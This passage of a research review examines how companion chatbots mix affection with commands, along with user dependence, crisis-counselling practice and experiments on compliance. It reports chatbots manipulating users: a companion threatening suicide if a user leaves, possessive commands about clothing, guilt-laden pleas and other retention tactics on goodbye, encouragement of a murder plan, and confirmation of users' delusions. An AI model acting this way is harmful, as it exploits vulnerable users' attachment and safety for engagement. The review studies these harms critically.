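Sharma and colleagues rated how attached each user seemed, giving "you understand me better than anyone" as an example of moderate attachment. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users were more attached. Attachment and a tendency to treat Claude as an authority were the factors most strongly associated with these signs. One would expect this pattern if closeness makes users less likely to resist instructions.

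The measure could create part of that association. It counts a user who acts on bad advice only if the conversation shows it, for instance if the user comes back and writes, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Attached users may be more likely to come back and say so. Longer conversations also give people more chances to express both attachment and regret. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500.

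In one study, users showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude in 3,850 conversations. The worst cases included people who asked whether to shower or eat first. Some of these users dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided other help even though Claude recommended it. Most of the reliant users still had some support from other people. The study has only one observation of each conversation, so it cannot show whether that support was shrinking.

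Anthropic cautions in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that descriptions from this tool sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because the tool's prompts slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. This problem matters most for the quoted phrases and the ranking of scripts above commands, because Sharma and colleagues derived both from the descriptions. It matters less for the severity ratings, which came from an earlier step.

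Neither study counts how often affection and commands occur together, and nor do Nguyen and colleagues, whose conversations from Character.AI and Replika appeared earlier.

| Study | Chatbot's affection | Chatbot's directives | User's attachment or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Romance, friendship and claims of a unique connection | Only for self-harm and violence | Romance and friendship towards the chatbot |
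| Sharma and colleagues | Not rated | Scripts, decisions, advice and direct commands | Attachment, reliance and deference to authority |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not coded | Not coded | 14 behaviours, including deference |

Researchers counting replies that contain both affection and a directive would need to compare the result with the share expected by chance. If 10% of replies contained affection and 20% contained a directive, 2% would be expected to contain both. A much higher figure would suggest that chatbots tend to combine the two. Researchers would also need to record whether each directive sent the user toward other sources of support or away from them.

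### Replies that combine affection and commands

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen of them also shared screenshots of their chats, which they chose in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Most used companion products, but five had their relationship with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek.

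One woman told her Character.AI companion that she planned to wear a dress to a party. The companion answered, "No, don't put on this dress. It doesn't look good. Change your clothes," and added that she would attract attention. The reply contains two commands and no expression of attachment. But the woman also recalled the companion calling her the most important person in its life and more or less proposing marriage. A researcher who coded one reply at a time would miss this combination of commands and affection across the relationship.

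Declarations of a special bond together with rules about clothes and other people's attention resemble the pattern in the theory of coercive control. However, Chen and Hiniker do not report that the user changed what she wore. She grew tired of the companion's possessiveness and decided to end the relationship.

When the user tried to leave, the chatbot said, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." This reply combines affection with a directive, since the chatbot claims to need her and pleads with her to stay. The threat also makes her responsible for what happens if she goes. De Freitas's idea of caregiving-system capture describes this well, because the user can protect the character only by continuing to talk to it. Such a reply can do harm without creating dependence. She left anyway, but the threat frightened her even though she knew the character was not a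 real person, and she said she was now scared to try another relationship with an AI.

Both replies came from one character, which another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a book the woman did not know. The chatbot may have been imitating a disturbed fictional lover. If so, the replies are poor evidence of what companion chatbots usually say. They are also weak support for Chen and Hiniker's conclusion that companies design companions to hold on to users. The researchers studied users' accounts and chat excerpts, and had no access to the companies' instructions or training methods. Another participant's experience is better evidence of a commercial motive. Arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to reconcile with it.

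Replika gave a gentler mix of command and emotional attachment when a young woman told her companion that she would like to go out and talk to people instead. It agreed that this might be good for her and said, "You should talk to people. But until then, you always have me." The reply directs her towards other people but also offers the chatbot as company in the meantime, which is relational framing and perhaps a claim to a special bond.

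In attachment theory, this reply could make the companion a secure base, giving her the confidence to go out because she has someone to return to if the evening goes badly. The companion could also be only a safe haven that makes staying in easier, especially since the reply gives no date for "until then". She had earlier asked Replika whether she would die alone, and it had told her that she would meet many people and that "you have me". She said that phrase changed how she saw the companion, from something like a tool to something like a person. Her relationship with it lasted between one and three months. After an exam, she decided to delete the app because she no longer needed its support, although its farewell made her hesitate. This looks more like temporary comfort than dependence. She was describing events from several years earlier and did not share chat excerpts.

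Other participants' companions combined affection with directives in less obvious ways. One man's ChatGPT companion told him "Now go enjoy your day, okay?" as he left for school and asked to hear that night how it had gone. Like the invented "Call your sister, then come back and tell me everything", the reply encourages him to do something away from the chatbot and then return to it. When another woman visited her boyfriend in his city, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". She had already started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend" in their chats because the companion responded better to that. Its jealous messages alone had led her to change what she said, without any order to do so, and a count of explicit commands would miss this.

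Chatbots can also protect someone by combining affection with instructions. In the logs collected by Moore and colleagues, a chatbot told a user in severe distress, "I can stay with you right now", and then asked the user to put down a knife. In another case, a chatbot used closeness in the same way, but its instruction encouraged murder. A man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and told him that if he still wanted revenge afterwards, he should "do it with her beside you".

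These cases show that chatbots mix emotional attachment with commands, but not how often. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and contacted some who had already written publicly about their relationships with chatbots. They asked participants for memorable moments, so uneventful conversations were unlikely to be included.

### Deference and harm in companion conversations

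The conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied provide better evidence of how users behave. Three to five readers coded each conversation, and the researchers kept a label only if most readers agreed on it. The main result was that 63.2% of the 114 conversations contained behaviour relevant to overreliance. All the codes describe users, so this figure does not directly measure what the chatbots wrote.

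That percentage also covers much more than emotional dependence. The most widespread behaviour, found in 58 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Behaviours closer to dependence were much rarer. Users made exclusive claims about the chatbot in five conversations, said they did not need to talk to others in five, and returned to it compulsively in one. These behaviours therefore appeared in at most 11 of the 114 conversations, or just under 10%.

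Of users' 12,726 turns, 9.8% contained at least one of the 14 behaviours, and about 61% of those came from five conversations, so a few people showed such behaviour repeatedly and most only briefly. Many of the recordings were too short to show dependence developing. Half of the donors whose chats were dated had histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

The behaviour most closely related to directives is *emotional deference*, in which a user lets the chatbot make an important emotional judgement, such as whether they are overthinking a relationship problem. It appeared 87 times in 13 conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found that, of the five most common behaviours, deference occurred together with harm the fewest times in total, but the most relative to how often it appeared.

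| User's behaviour | Times observed | Pairings with harm | Pairings per 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Turning to it for emotional support | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Deferring to its judgement | 87 | 20 | 23 |

Some of these pairings are true almost by definition, because the researchers count dependency as a harm and someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort is likely to receive both labels. Without the dependency pairings, deference falls to about 16 per 100 and turning to the chatbot for support to about 8, so deference is still the highest. This is a modest reason to take the loss of independent judgement at least as seriously as affection. The evidence is limited because all the harm came from 12 users and one observation could form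 several pairings. People may also defer more when they are already upset.

One of the 12 discussed her relationship with a Character.AI or Replika companion called Gackt, which was sometimes harsh with her. When Gackt blamed her own habits for her problems and urged her to change, she resented it and objected that she did not need it to rescue her, as reactance theory predicts. Yet she also deferred to Gackt and was attached to it. She kept asking for its advice, warned that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up, and at one point suggested that she and Gackt date instead.

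Another woman treated her companion, Alaric, as a romantic partner. It expressed care and admiration for her and encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. She credited it with helping to keep her alive, but she also felt guilty about not spending more time with it and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back.

The researchers recorded displacement and divorce as harms only once each. These low numbers are weak evidence that companions leave other relationships intact, because a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it. A few conversations show what happened when a companion encouraged a user to seek support from other people. One woman followed the advice of her companion, Lexa, to talk to others about her problems, and said this had helped her improve as a person. When Lexa encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she was beginning to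 hate herself and could not afford one.

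## How trained helpers use warmth and instruction, and how chatbots compare

Crisis-line volunteers and therapists also comfort distressed people and tell them what to do, and researchers have studied their methods for more than half a century. Most of these studies measured suicidal behaviour or mood, so they help to show whether warmth and instruction work well together but provide little evidence on whether people come to depend on the helper. They also provide a standard for judging chatbots, because a reply that would be poor practice from a trained person needs some other justification from a chatbot.

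### Firm instructions in an emergency

The best argument for combining affection and commands is that it may help in emergencies. Someone about to harm themselves may be unable to weigh their options. If they are told "Go to the hospital now", they will probably be glad later that they went, and they may be more willing to go if the instruction comes from someone who seems to care about them. The instruction also sends them to other people. Anyone who wants to rule out the combination entirely has to account for such cases, including those of users who credit a chatbot with saving their life.

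The 17 licensed therapists interviewed for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) likewise said they usually avoid telling clients what to do but become directive when a client may be in danger. One thought a chatbot should have told a suicidal user "you need to go to the ER" (the emergency room) instead of inviting them to contact a hotline. Another would have stayed on the phone until the user reached help rather than take their word that they would go. Staying on the phone is kind and also lets the therapist check that the client is safe, whereas a chatbot that only exchanges text has to rely on what the user says.

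This argument applies only to the minutes or hours when someone is in danger, so it does not justify commands about a user's job, clothes or partner. Even in a crisis, people disagree about how quickly a machine should step in. *Patients' and Health Care Professionals' Expectations of Virtual Therapeutic Agents* reports a survey about a digital assistant for people receiving outpatient aftercare. Clinicians wanted it to encourage patients in a crisis to turn to friends, family or therapists. Patients wanted the chance to ask for help themselves first, although half thought the assistant should request help directly, preferably from a therapist.

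### Accepting and directive styles on crisis lines

Most calls to a crisis line leave time to talk, and less evidence supports a firm manner in those calls. For *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle (1997) had observers listen unannounced to 617 calls from 263 suicidal people to two suicide prevention centres in Quebec. The 110 volunteers who answered had at least 32 hours of training, but none in a particular style. Ethics committees had forbidden recording, so the observers sorted each of the volunteers' 66,953 responses into one of 20 categories as they heard it.

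A statistical procedure then sorted the calls into two groups by similarity. In 391 calls the volunteers expressed more acceptance and approval, a style that Mishara and Daigle call Rogerian, after the psychologist Carl Rogers. In the other 226, the directive calls, they asked more questions and gave more information and advice. Among the calls for which observers rated mood, the caller's mood improved in 64 of 390 accepting calls (16%) and 21 of 224 directive ones (9%). In accepting calls, volunteers more often persuaded the caller to agree not to attempt suicide and to take some follow-up step (72% against 61%), and fewer callers hung up early (11% against 20%).

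Every volunteer had to assess the risk and press for an agreement, so even the most accepting calls contained directives, and the results are not evidence for warmth without direction. They also do not prove that the volunteer's style affected the outcome, because a volunteer may give more orders when a call is already going badly. Even remarks such as "Speak louder, I can't hear you" counted towards classing a call as directive, so a bad line could both help put a call in that group and make the caller hang up.

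The results for repeat callers are the most relevant to heavy users of chatbots. About a quarter of the callers rang often, over long periods, with the same problems. Their mood, like that of other callers, improved more when volunteers were accepting. But acceptance made no significant difference to whether they made an agreement or how urgent the volunteers judged their suicide risk to be, although it did for other callers.

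Researchers who monitored 1,431 crisis calls to 14 helplines linked empathy, respect and collaborative problem-solving to better outcomes, but found no such link for active listening. The Australian men interviewed for *Put your personality into the call* had similar wishes. They wanted warmth and authenticity from a counsellor first, then a chance to tell their story, then a referral to further support if they needed one. Some had ended a call because they felt no connection.

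Callers generally become less suicidal during a call. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress afterwards. The 1,085 suicidal callers in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) also improved during their calls to eight American centres. But people tend to ring when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later without help. Only 35% of the American callers took part in the follow-up, so the longer-term results may describe those who were doing well enough to answer.

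### Caring letters

A trial in San Francisco tested warmth with almost no instruction. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) followed people admitted to psychiatric units between 1969 and 1974 because they were depressed or suicidal. Of these, 843 had refused further treatment or given it up within a month of leaving hospital. The researchers randomly chose 389 to receive short letters from the staff member who had interviewed them in hospital, and did not contact the other 454. The letters came monthly at first and then less often, 24 in all over five years.

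In a typical letter, the writer hoped that things were going well and said the staff would be glad to get a note if the patient wished to send one. If a patient had written, the staff replied to what they had said in the next letter. The staff avoided asking for specific information or action because they believed that contact would help only if it made no demands. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back appreciatively, and one called the sender "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered". The staff stopped writing to the eleven people who asked them to.

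During the first two years, the suicide rate was about twice as high among people who received no letters. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it sounds because Motto and Bostrom used a one-tailed test, which can detect only a benefit, and got a p-value of 0.043. A test that could also detect harm would have given about 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference over the full five years was not significant, and by the fourteenth year it had disappeared.

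Later studies of similar messages have had mixed results. In *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 1,318 psychiatric inpatients to receive either 13 e-mails over two years or usual care. Ten people in the e-mail group died, three of them by suicide, compared with 14 deaths from any cause in the usual-care group. MSRC's *Caring Contacts* summarises a study of military personnel in which such messages cut the odds of a suicide attempt by 48%. According to MDedge's *What Effect Can Caring Message Intervention Have*, caring letters to veterans made no difference to deaths or suicide-related events, but recipients used outpatient mental health services more.

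The San Francisco letters also led some people back to other support, which matters for the dispute over whether chatbots displace such support or complement it. A few patients who were embarrassed about having refused treatment, or did not know how to return to it, asked the person who had written to them for help, although the letters had not told them to. Warmth from a near-stranger seems to have made a service easier to approach, as a secure base should.

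A chatbot that says "I missed you" resembles these letters in tone, but the hospital staff gave patients no reason to feel that not replying would hurt anyone. The staff also wrote 24 times in five years, whereas a chatbot can send 24 messages in an evening. A letter every three months could not replace a friend, so the trial provides no evidence about warm messages as frequent as a chatbot's.

### Promises and plans

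The *no-suicide contract* is a closer human parallel to an affectionate command. A clinician asks a suicidal patient to promise, aloud or in writing, not to harm themselves and to seek help in a crisis. Clinicians have long hoped that the promise would strengthen their relationship with the patient. *No-Suicide Contracts* (2002) agrees that it can, but warns that it can also anger patients and introduce coercion. *The case against no-suicide contracts* (Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner, 2006) concludes that no empirical evidence supports the contracts' effectiveness.

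The objection most relevant to chatbots is that patients may hide suicidal thoughts "for fear that they will disappoint their treating clinicians", as the review *Safety Planning* warns. The bond then makes the patient less safe, because the clinician no longer hears about the danger. A user who has promised an affectionate chatbot to stay alive, or to ring a sister, could lie to it for the same reason.

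No-suicide contracts may also serve the clinician more than the patient. *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?* (2008) suggests that clinicians may coerce patients to protect themselves, and describes strong opposition from both patients and nurses. Barbara Stanley, a psychologist who helped devise an alternative called *safety planning*, told HCPLive (*Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*) that only the patient gives anything in such a contract, and that patients think it makes the clinician or the institution feel better.

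In safety planning, the patient and clinician work out together what the patient will do in a crisis. *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) compared a similar method with contracts for safety among 97 American soldiers at emergency mental health appointments. All the soldiers received supportive listening, crisis telephone numbers and a referral. For the contract, the therapist then asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they could keep themselves safe if they went home. The other 65 worked with the therapist to identify their warning signs, ways to calm down, and friends or relatives they would feel comfortable contacting, and handwrote the plan on a card. About half of these 65 also discussed their reasons for living, which made no measurable difference.

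Over six months, three of the 65 soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, compared with five of the 32 who had been asked for a promise. Bryan and colleagues estimated the rates at 5% and 19% after accounting for dropouts. The soldiers with plans also spent fewer days in hospital, and their suicidal thoughts declined faster. Everyone was listened to sympathetically, so warmth alone cannot explain the difference.

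But only eight soldiers attempted suicide, so one or two more or fewer would have changed the result considerably. The researchers had hoped to recruit 360 soldiers, but an administrative closure stopped enrolment for a year. By chance, 41% of the contract group had attempted suicide at least twice before, compared with 26% of those who made plans. That imbalance was not statistically significant, but in a trial this small it could explain part of the difference in results.

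Larger studies have found similar results. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a pooled estimate for adults in which safety planning reduced the risk of suicidal behaviour by 43% (plausible range 20% to 59%). It also describes a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues of veterans in emergency departments. Those who made a safety plan and then received follow-up calls had about half as much suicidal behaviour over six months as those who had usual care, and twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient appointment. Stanley's team did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Because the patients with plans also received calls, the study cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of someone continuing to take an interest. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*,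 a narrative review, concludes that plans seem to work better as part of wider care than alone.

These practices suggest how to distinguish help from control. In a good plan, the person in distress chooses the steps, some of which put them in touch with other people. The helper may be warm, but the person doesn't have to comply to spare the helper's feelings. In coercive control, someone else decides what the person does, keeps them away from other people, and uses guilt to make them comply.

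A counsellor talking to the man who has been alone all weekend might ask whom he has enjoyed talking to in the past, and whether he could ring that person tonight. He names his sister, and they discuss what he will do if she doesn't answer. A chatbot that says "I missed you this weekend, and I love our talks. Call your sister tonight" also directs him to his sister, but it chooses her for him with no information about whether they get on. One that says "Stay with me tonight, I get so lonely without you" gives him no say, directs him to nobody else and uses its supposed loneliness as a reason for him to obey. No trial has tested these features one at a time, so nobody knows which of them matters most.

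### Therapists and chatbots given the same messages

Scholich and colleagues compared therapists and chatbots directly. They wrote two sets of five or six messages from fictional clients. One client was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the other described depression and social anxiety before mentioning suicidal thoughts. The 17 therapists and seven chatbots each wrote a reply to every message. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Replika and Character.AI, all in the versions available in May 2024. Two raters counted how often each reply contained techniques such as reassurance or a suggestion.

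The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (U = 12.5, P = .003). They also offered much more reassurance and asked for less detail. But they wrote far more, averaging 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. The last two columns of the table adjust for this by dividing each average count by the average length.

| Technique | Chatbots | Therapists | Chatbots, per 100 words | Therapists, per 100 words |
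|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Requests for detail | 3.4 | 6.6 | 0.24 | 1.68 |
| Reassurance | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Helper's own feelings or experience of the session | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Therapists were slightly more directive per word than chatbots, but chatbots gave users more instructions in total. The total probably matters more to someone who has to decide what to do. The finding that chatbots asked fewer questions is firmer because it holds both per word and in total. Therapists asked for detail about seven times as often per word.

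None of these techniques expresses attachment as defined earlier. The closest is the last one, which the therapists used at least as often as the chatbots. Trained helpers evidently do sometimes mention their own feelings, so a rule that chatbots must never do so would be stricter than ordinary therapeutic practice. "I'm worried about what you've told me" and "I need you" differ in what the client has to do in response.

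The therapists praised the chatbots for acknowledging the clients' feelings but disliked the advice that followed. One compared Replika to a trainee who wants to help and so tells clients what to do. Pi, a companion chatbot, told the first client "you deserve to be with someone who respects and supports you" after hearing a few lines about the girlfriend. A therapist thought this was risky and possibly unfair to the girlfriend. Pi's reply shows how sympathy for a user can turn into advice against someone close to them. Claude went further when it labelled partners "toxic" based on one person's account.

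When the second client mentioned suicide, the chatbots became less directive, while the therapists became more directive. Pi wrote "please don't do that", a command that gives the person nothing to do instead. Only three of the seven chatbots supplied a specific emergency number, and two of those did so late. Gemini, by contrast, mentioned a suicide prevention hotline before the client raised the subject. The therapists ranked ChatGPT above the more companionable Pi and Replika for handling this conversation, whereas their rankings for the first conversation did not differ significantly.

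The comparison has two weaknesses besides its small size. The clients' messages were fixed in advance, so therapists who asked questions never got answers, and the researchers could not see whether asking led to better advice. The chatbots were also the versions available in early 2024, and newer tests show that some models have changed a great deal since then.

### Simulated users in distress

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on simulated users, which let them study replies to people in danger without putting anyone at risk. They collected 40 reported cases of a chatbot reinforcing someone's delusions and had a language model combine features of these cases into 30 fictional people. Some were emotionally dependent on an AI, some believed an AI was conscious or godlike, and some believed they had received a spiritual revelation.

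A second language model played each person for 16 turns. The person chatted casually at first, then mentioned mild distress, then distress that disturbed their sleep or concentration. In the last four turns, they talked about suicide, self-harm or hurting others. Each fictional person also had a matching conversation with the same pattern of distress but no delusion, so the researchers could see what difference the delusion made.

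A third model scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm, and whether it directed the user to professional, medical, psychological or social support. The last score is close to a count of directives to seek other support. Human raters agreed well with the model on all three scores, but much less on how empathetic the replies were.

In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. Delusions also made some of the small models less likely to refer users to support in the last four turns, when the danger was greatest. OLMo-3-7B referred the user at least once in those turns in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. Qwen3-30B did so in 37% and 11%, respectively.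 Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B referred users with delusions more often than other users.

A high referral score doesn't always mean good help. Claude directed 67% of deluded users to support at the first hint of mild distress, which some of the patients surveyed about digital assistants might have found premature. A hotline number pasted into every reply also counts as much toward the score as a suggestion that fits the person's life. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a chatbot can be safe without being cold. Its replies were less clinical than Claude's and, by the less reliable empathy scores, less dismissive of users' feelings.

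When the open models validated a deluded user's feelings, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in the matching conversations. Clinicians who treat psychosis try to acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that the threat is real. Aquilina and colleagues mainly blame the models' acceptance of false beliefs. Long runs of such acceptance were associated with fewer referrals only when the user was deluded.

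But long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer referrals in both kinds of conversation. This may be a warning about warm replies to lonely users who have no delusions, because a chatbot that keeps comforting someone may be slower to suggest turning to anyone else. The pattern could also come from differences between models, if those that validated most also happened to refer least.

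A simulation cannot settle this, because no real person receives the comfort. The fictional users' distress rose on a fixed schedule, so no reply could have calmed them. They also could not phone a friend, follow the advice or come back the next night because they craved the company. The scores did not count declarations of love or need, so the test covers validation and directives but not expressions of attachment.

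Simulations are better suited to testing fixes. When told to rate the user's distress before replying, each small model recognised moderate distress in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion, so the models' failures did not come from overlooking distress. Rating distress first cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% when the user had no delusion, but by only about 3% when the user had one (odds ratio 0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97).

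The open models confirmed delusions less often when they were told to check for them and then work out how to respond. This approach depends on the model noticing the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the deluded turns. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake, flagging 62% of turns from users who were distressed but not deluded, so a safeguard built on that check would often treat ordinary despair as a false belief.

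## Short experiments on whether warmth makes users comply

Only experiments with real people can show whether affection makes a chatbot's instructions more effective. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying a chatbot's expressions of attachment and its instructions separately, though several come close. In these experiments, a needy plea from the chatbot kept people chatting less than half a minute longer, and most people followed a chatbot's advice without any show of affection. A friendly tone made no detectable difference to whether people wanted to make up after a quarrel.

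### Replies to a goodbye

A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" expresses attachment and tells the user to stay. This is the simplest case of combining the two, because the user can obey at once with almost no effort, and researchers can time how long the user stays. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how often apps send such replies and whether they keep users from leaving.

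The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. An app that earns money from engagement therefore sometimes gets a clear signal that a customer is about to leave.

They then tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user for four messages before each goodbye. Together, five of the apps answered 37.4% of goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, which lowers the rate for all six to 31%. Most of these conversations were with new accounts or new characters, so the apps may respond differently to people who have used them for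 months.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 adults each said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply, which was either neutral or used one of the five tactics. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment (shortened) | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed |
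|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
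| Claiming to be hurt or in need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. Claims of hurt or need, the tactic closest to an expression of attachment, appeared in about 8% of the five apps' replies to goodbyes.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, a tactic that involves no affection. The increase looks so large partly because people sent an average of only 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye, compared with 3.6 after the hint.

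People stayed only 26 seconds longer after the needy plea than after the neutral goodbye, the smallest increase for any of the replies. They stayed 21 seconds longer after a flat refusal to let them go than after the plea, but that difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.05, by a rough calculation from the published averages). The refusal also came with a role-played grab of the user's arm, so the two replies differed in more than affection. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that a claim of need makes "don't go" more effective.

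### Anger, guilt and politeness

Participants rated how angry, guilty, curious and entertained they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. This fits the theory of reactance, since people may have written back to complain. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra chatting. These explanations are tentative, because people gave their ratings after chatting, and arguing with Jessie could itself have made them angry.

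Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, a news article about the study, reports that some participants felt guilty and that all six tactics worked. But the researchers tested only five, and people can feel guilty without staying longer because of it. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little because participants had known the chatbot only briefly. De Freitas's later prediction that guilt appeals work better on users who are already attached therefore remains untested.

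Another experiment, with 1,160 people, varied the length of the chat before the goodbye. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. But the researchers did not test the needy plea again in that experiment, and ten more minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot would probably not have created a bond that makes a plea hard to refuse.

Politeness may have mattered more than guilt. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. Of those who received the needy plea, 54% answered politely and 21% pushed back. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough," while still trying to leave. Across all five tactics, three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

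### Why extra minutes are not dependence

A user who stays another ten minutes because a chatbot objects to their leaving may just be polite, as a guest would be with a host. Dependence would show in what the user did over the following days or weeks. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in Reddit posts for signs of addiction such as relapse, which could not appear in the ten minutes after a goodbye. Trials lasting several weeks can come closer to measuring dependence, and one trial of relationship-seeking AI included a measure of reliance.

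The needy plea may drive people away. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the wish to quit averaged 70 after the needy plea and 46 after a neutral goodbye. Hinting that the chatbot had more to say, which had kept people longest, did not increase the wish to quit. A company that wanted to keep its customers would therefore do better to make them curious than to have its chatbot plead with them.

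But these participants had no history with the app. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may hear the same plea as proof that it cares. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". These people were trying to leave for good, and some may have struggled to do so before, so a study of new users cannot show how such a message affects them.

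### Following advice without affection

Changing jobs or confronting a partner can be much harder for a user than staying a moment longer. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this more demanding kind of advice for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about a hobby.

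Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Nobody checked what either group had actually done. The hobby group's figure makes the first less striking, because it suggests that many people will say they followed a chatbot's suggestion, perhaps because the suggestion was easy to follow, because they had planned to do it anyway, or because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that they had.

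People also followed advice about serious matters. Among those whose problem was of "very high" severity, 62% reported following the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. A serious problem doesn't always lead to drastic advice, since a chatbot might tell someone with a grave illness to write down questions for the doctor. The researchers therefore also rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice.

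This compliance was not entirely uncritical. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. In the British trial, another model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so participants had less need to be suspicious than users of an ordinary chatbot.

Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups' wellbeing no longer differed. People who followed advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so they may just have been more ready to make changes. The trial provides no evidence on dependence. It also doesn't show whether people's contact with others changed, because the researchers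 combined a questionnaire on social life with measures of mood, sleep and health.

GPT-4o had no instructions to express love or need, so a chatbot evidently can get people to follow its advice without affection. If three-quarters of people already comply, a declaration of love could win over at most the remaining quarter. Affection might make more difference to instructions that people would normally refuse, such as an order to stop seeing a friend, but researchers have good ethical reasons not to give those.

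Two variations in the trial come close to testing whether warmth makes users comply. The researchers told some versions of the chatbot to give specific, practical advice and others to keep it general, and gave some versions personal details about the user. People were no more likely to follow specific advice than general advice. Personal details raised the rate at which people followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, whether the advice was specific or general. The researchers think this increase is more likely to have come from advice that better fit the person's situation than from the chatbot seeming closer to them.

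In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. Luettgau and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. People who seek compliments may receive more of them and also be more willing to take advice.

### Flattery and making up after a quarrel

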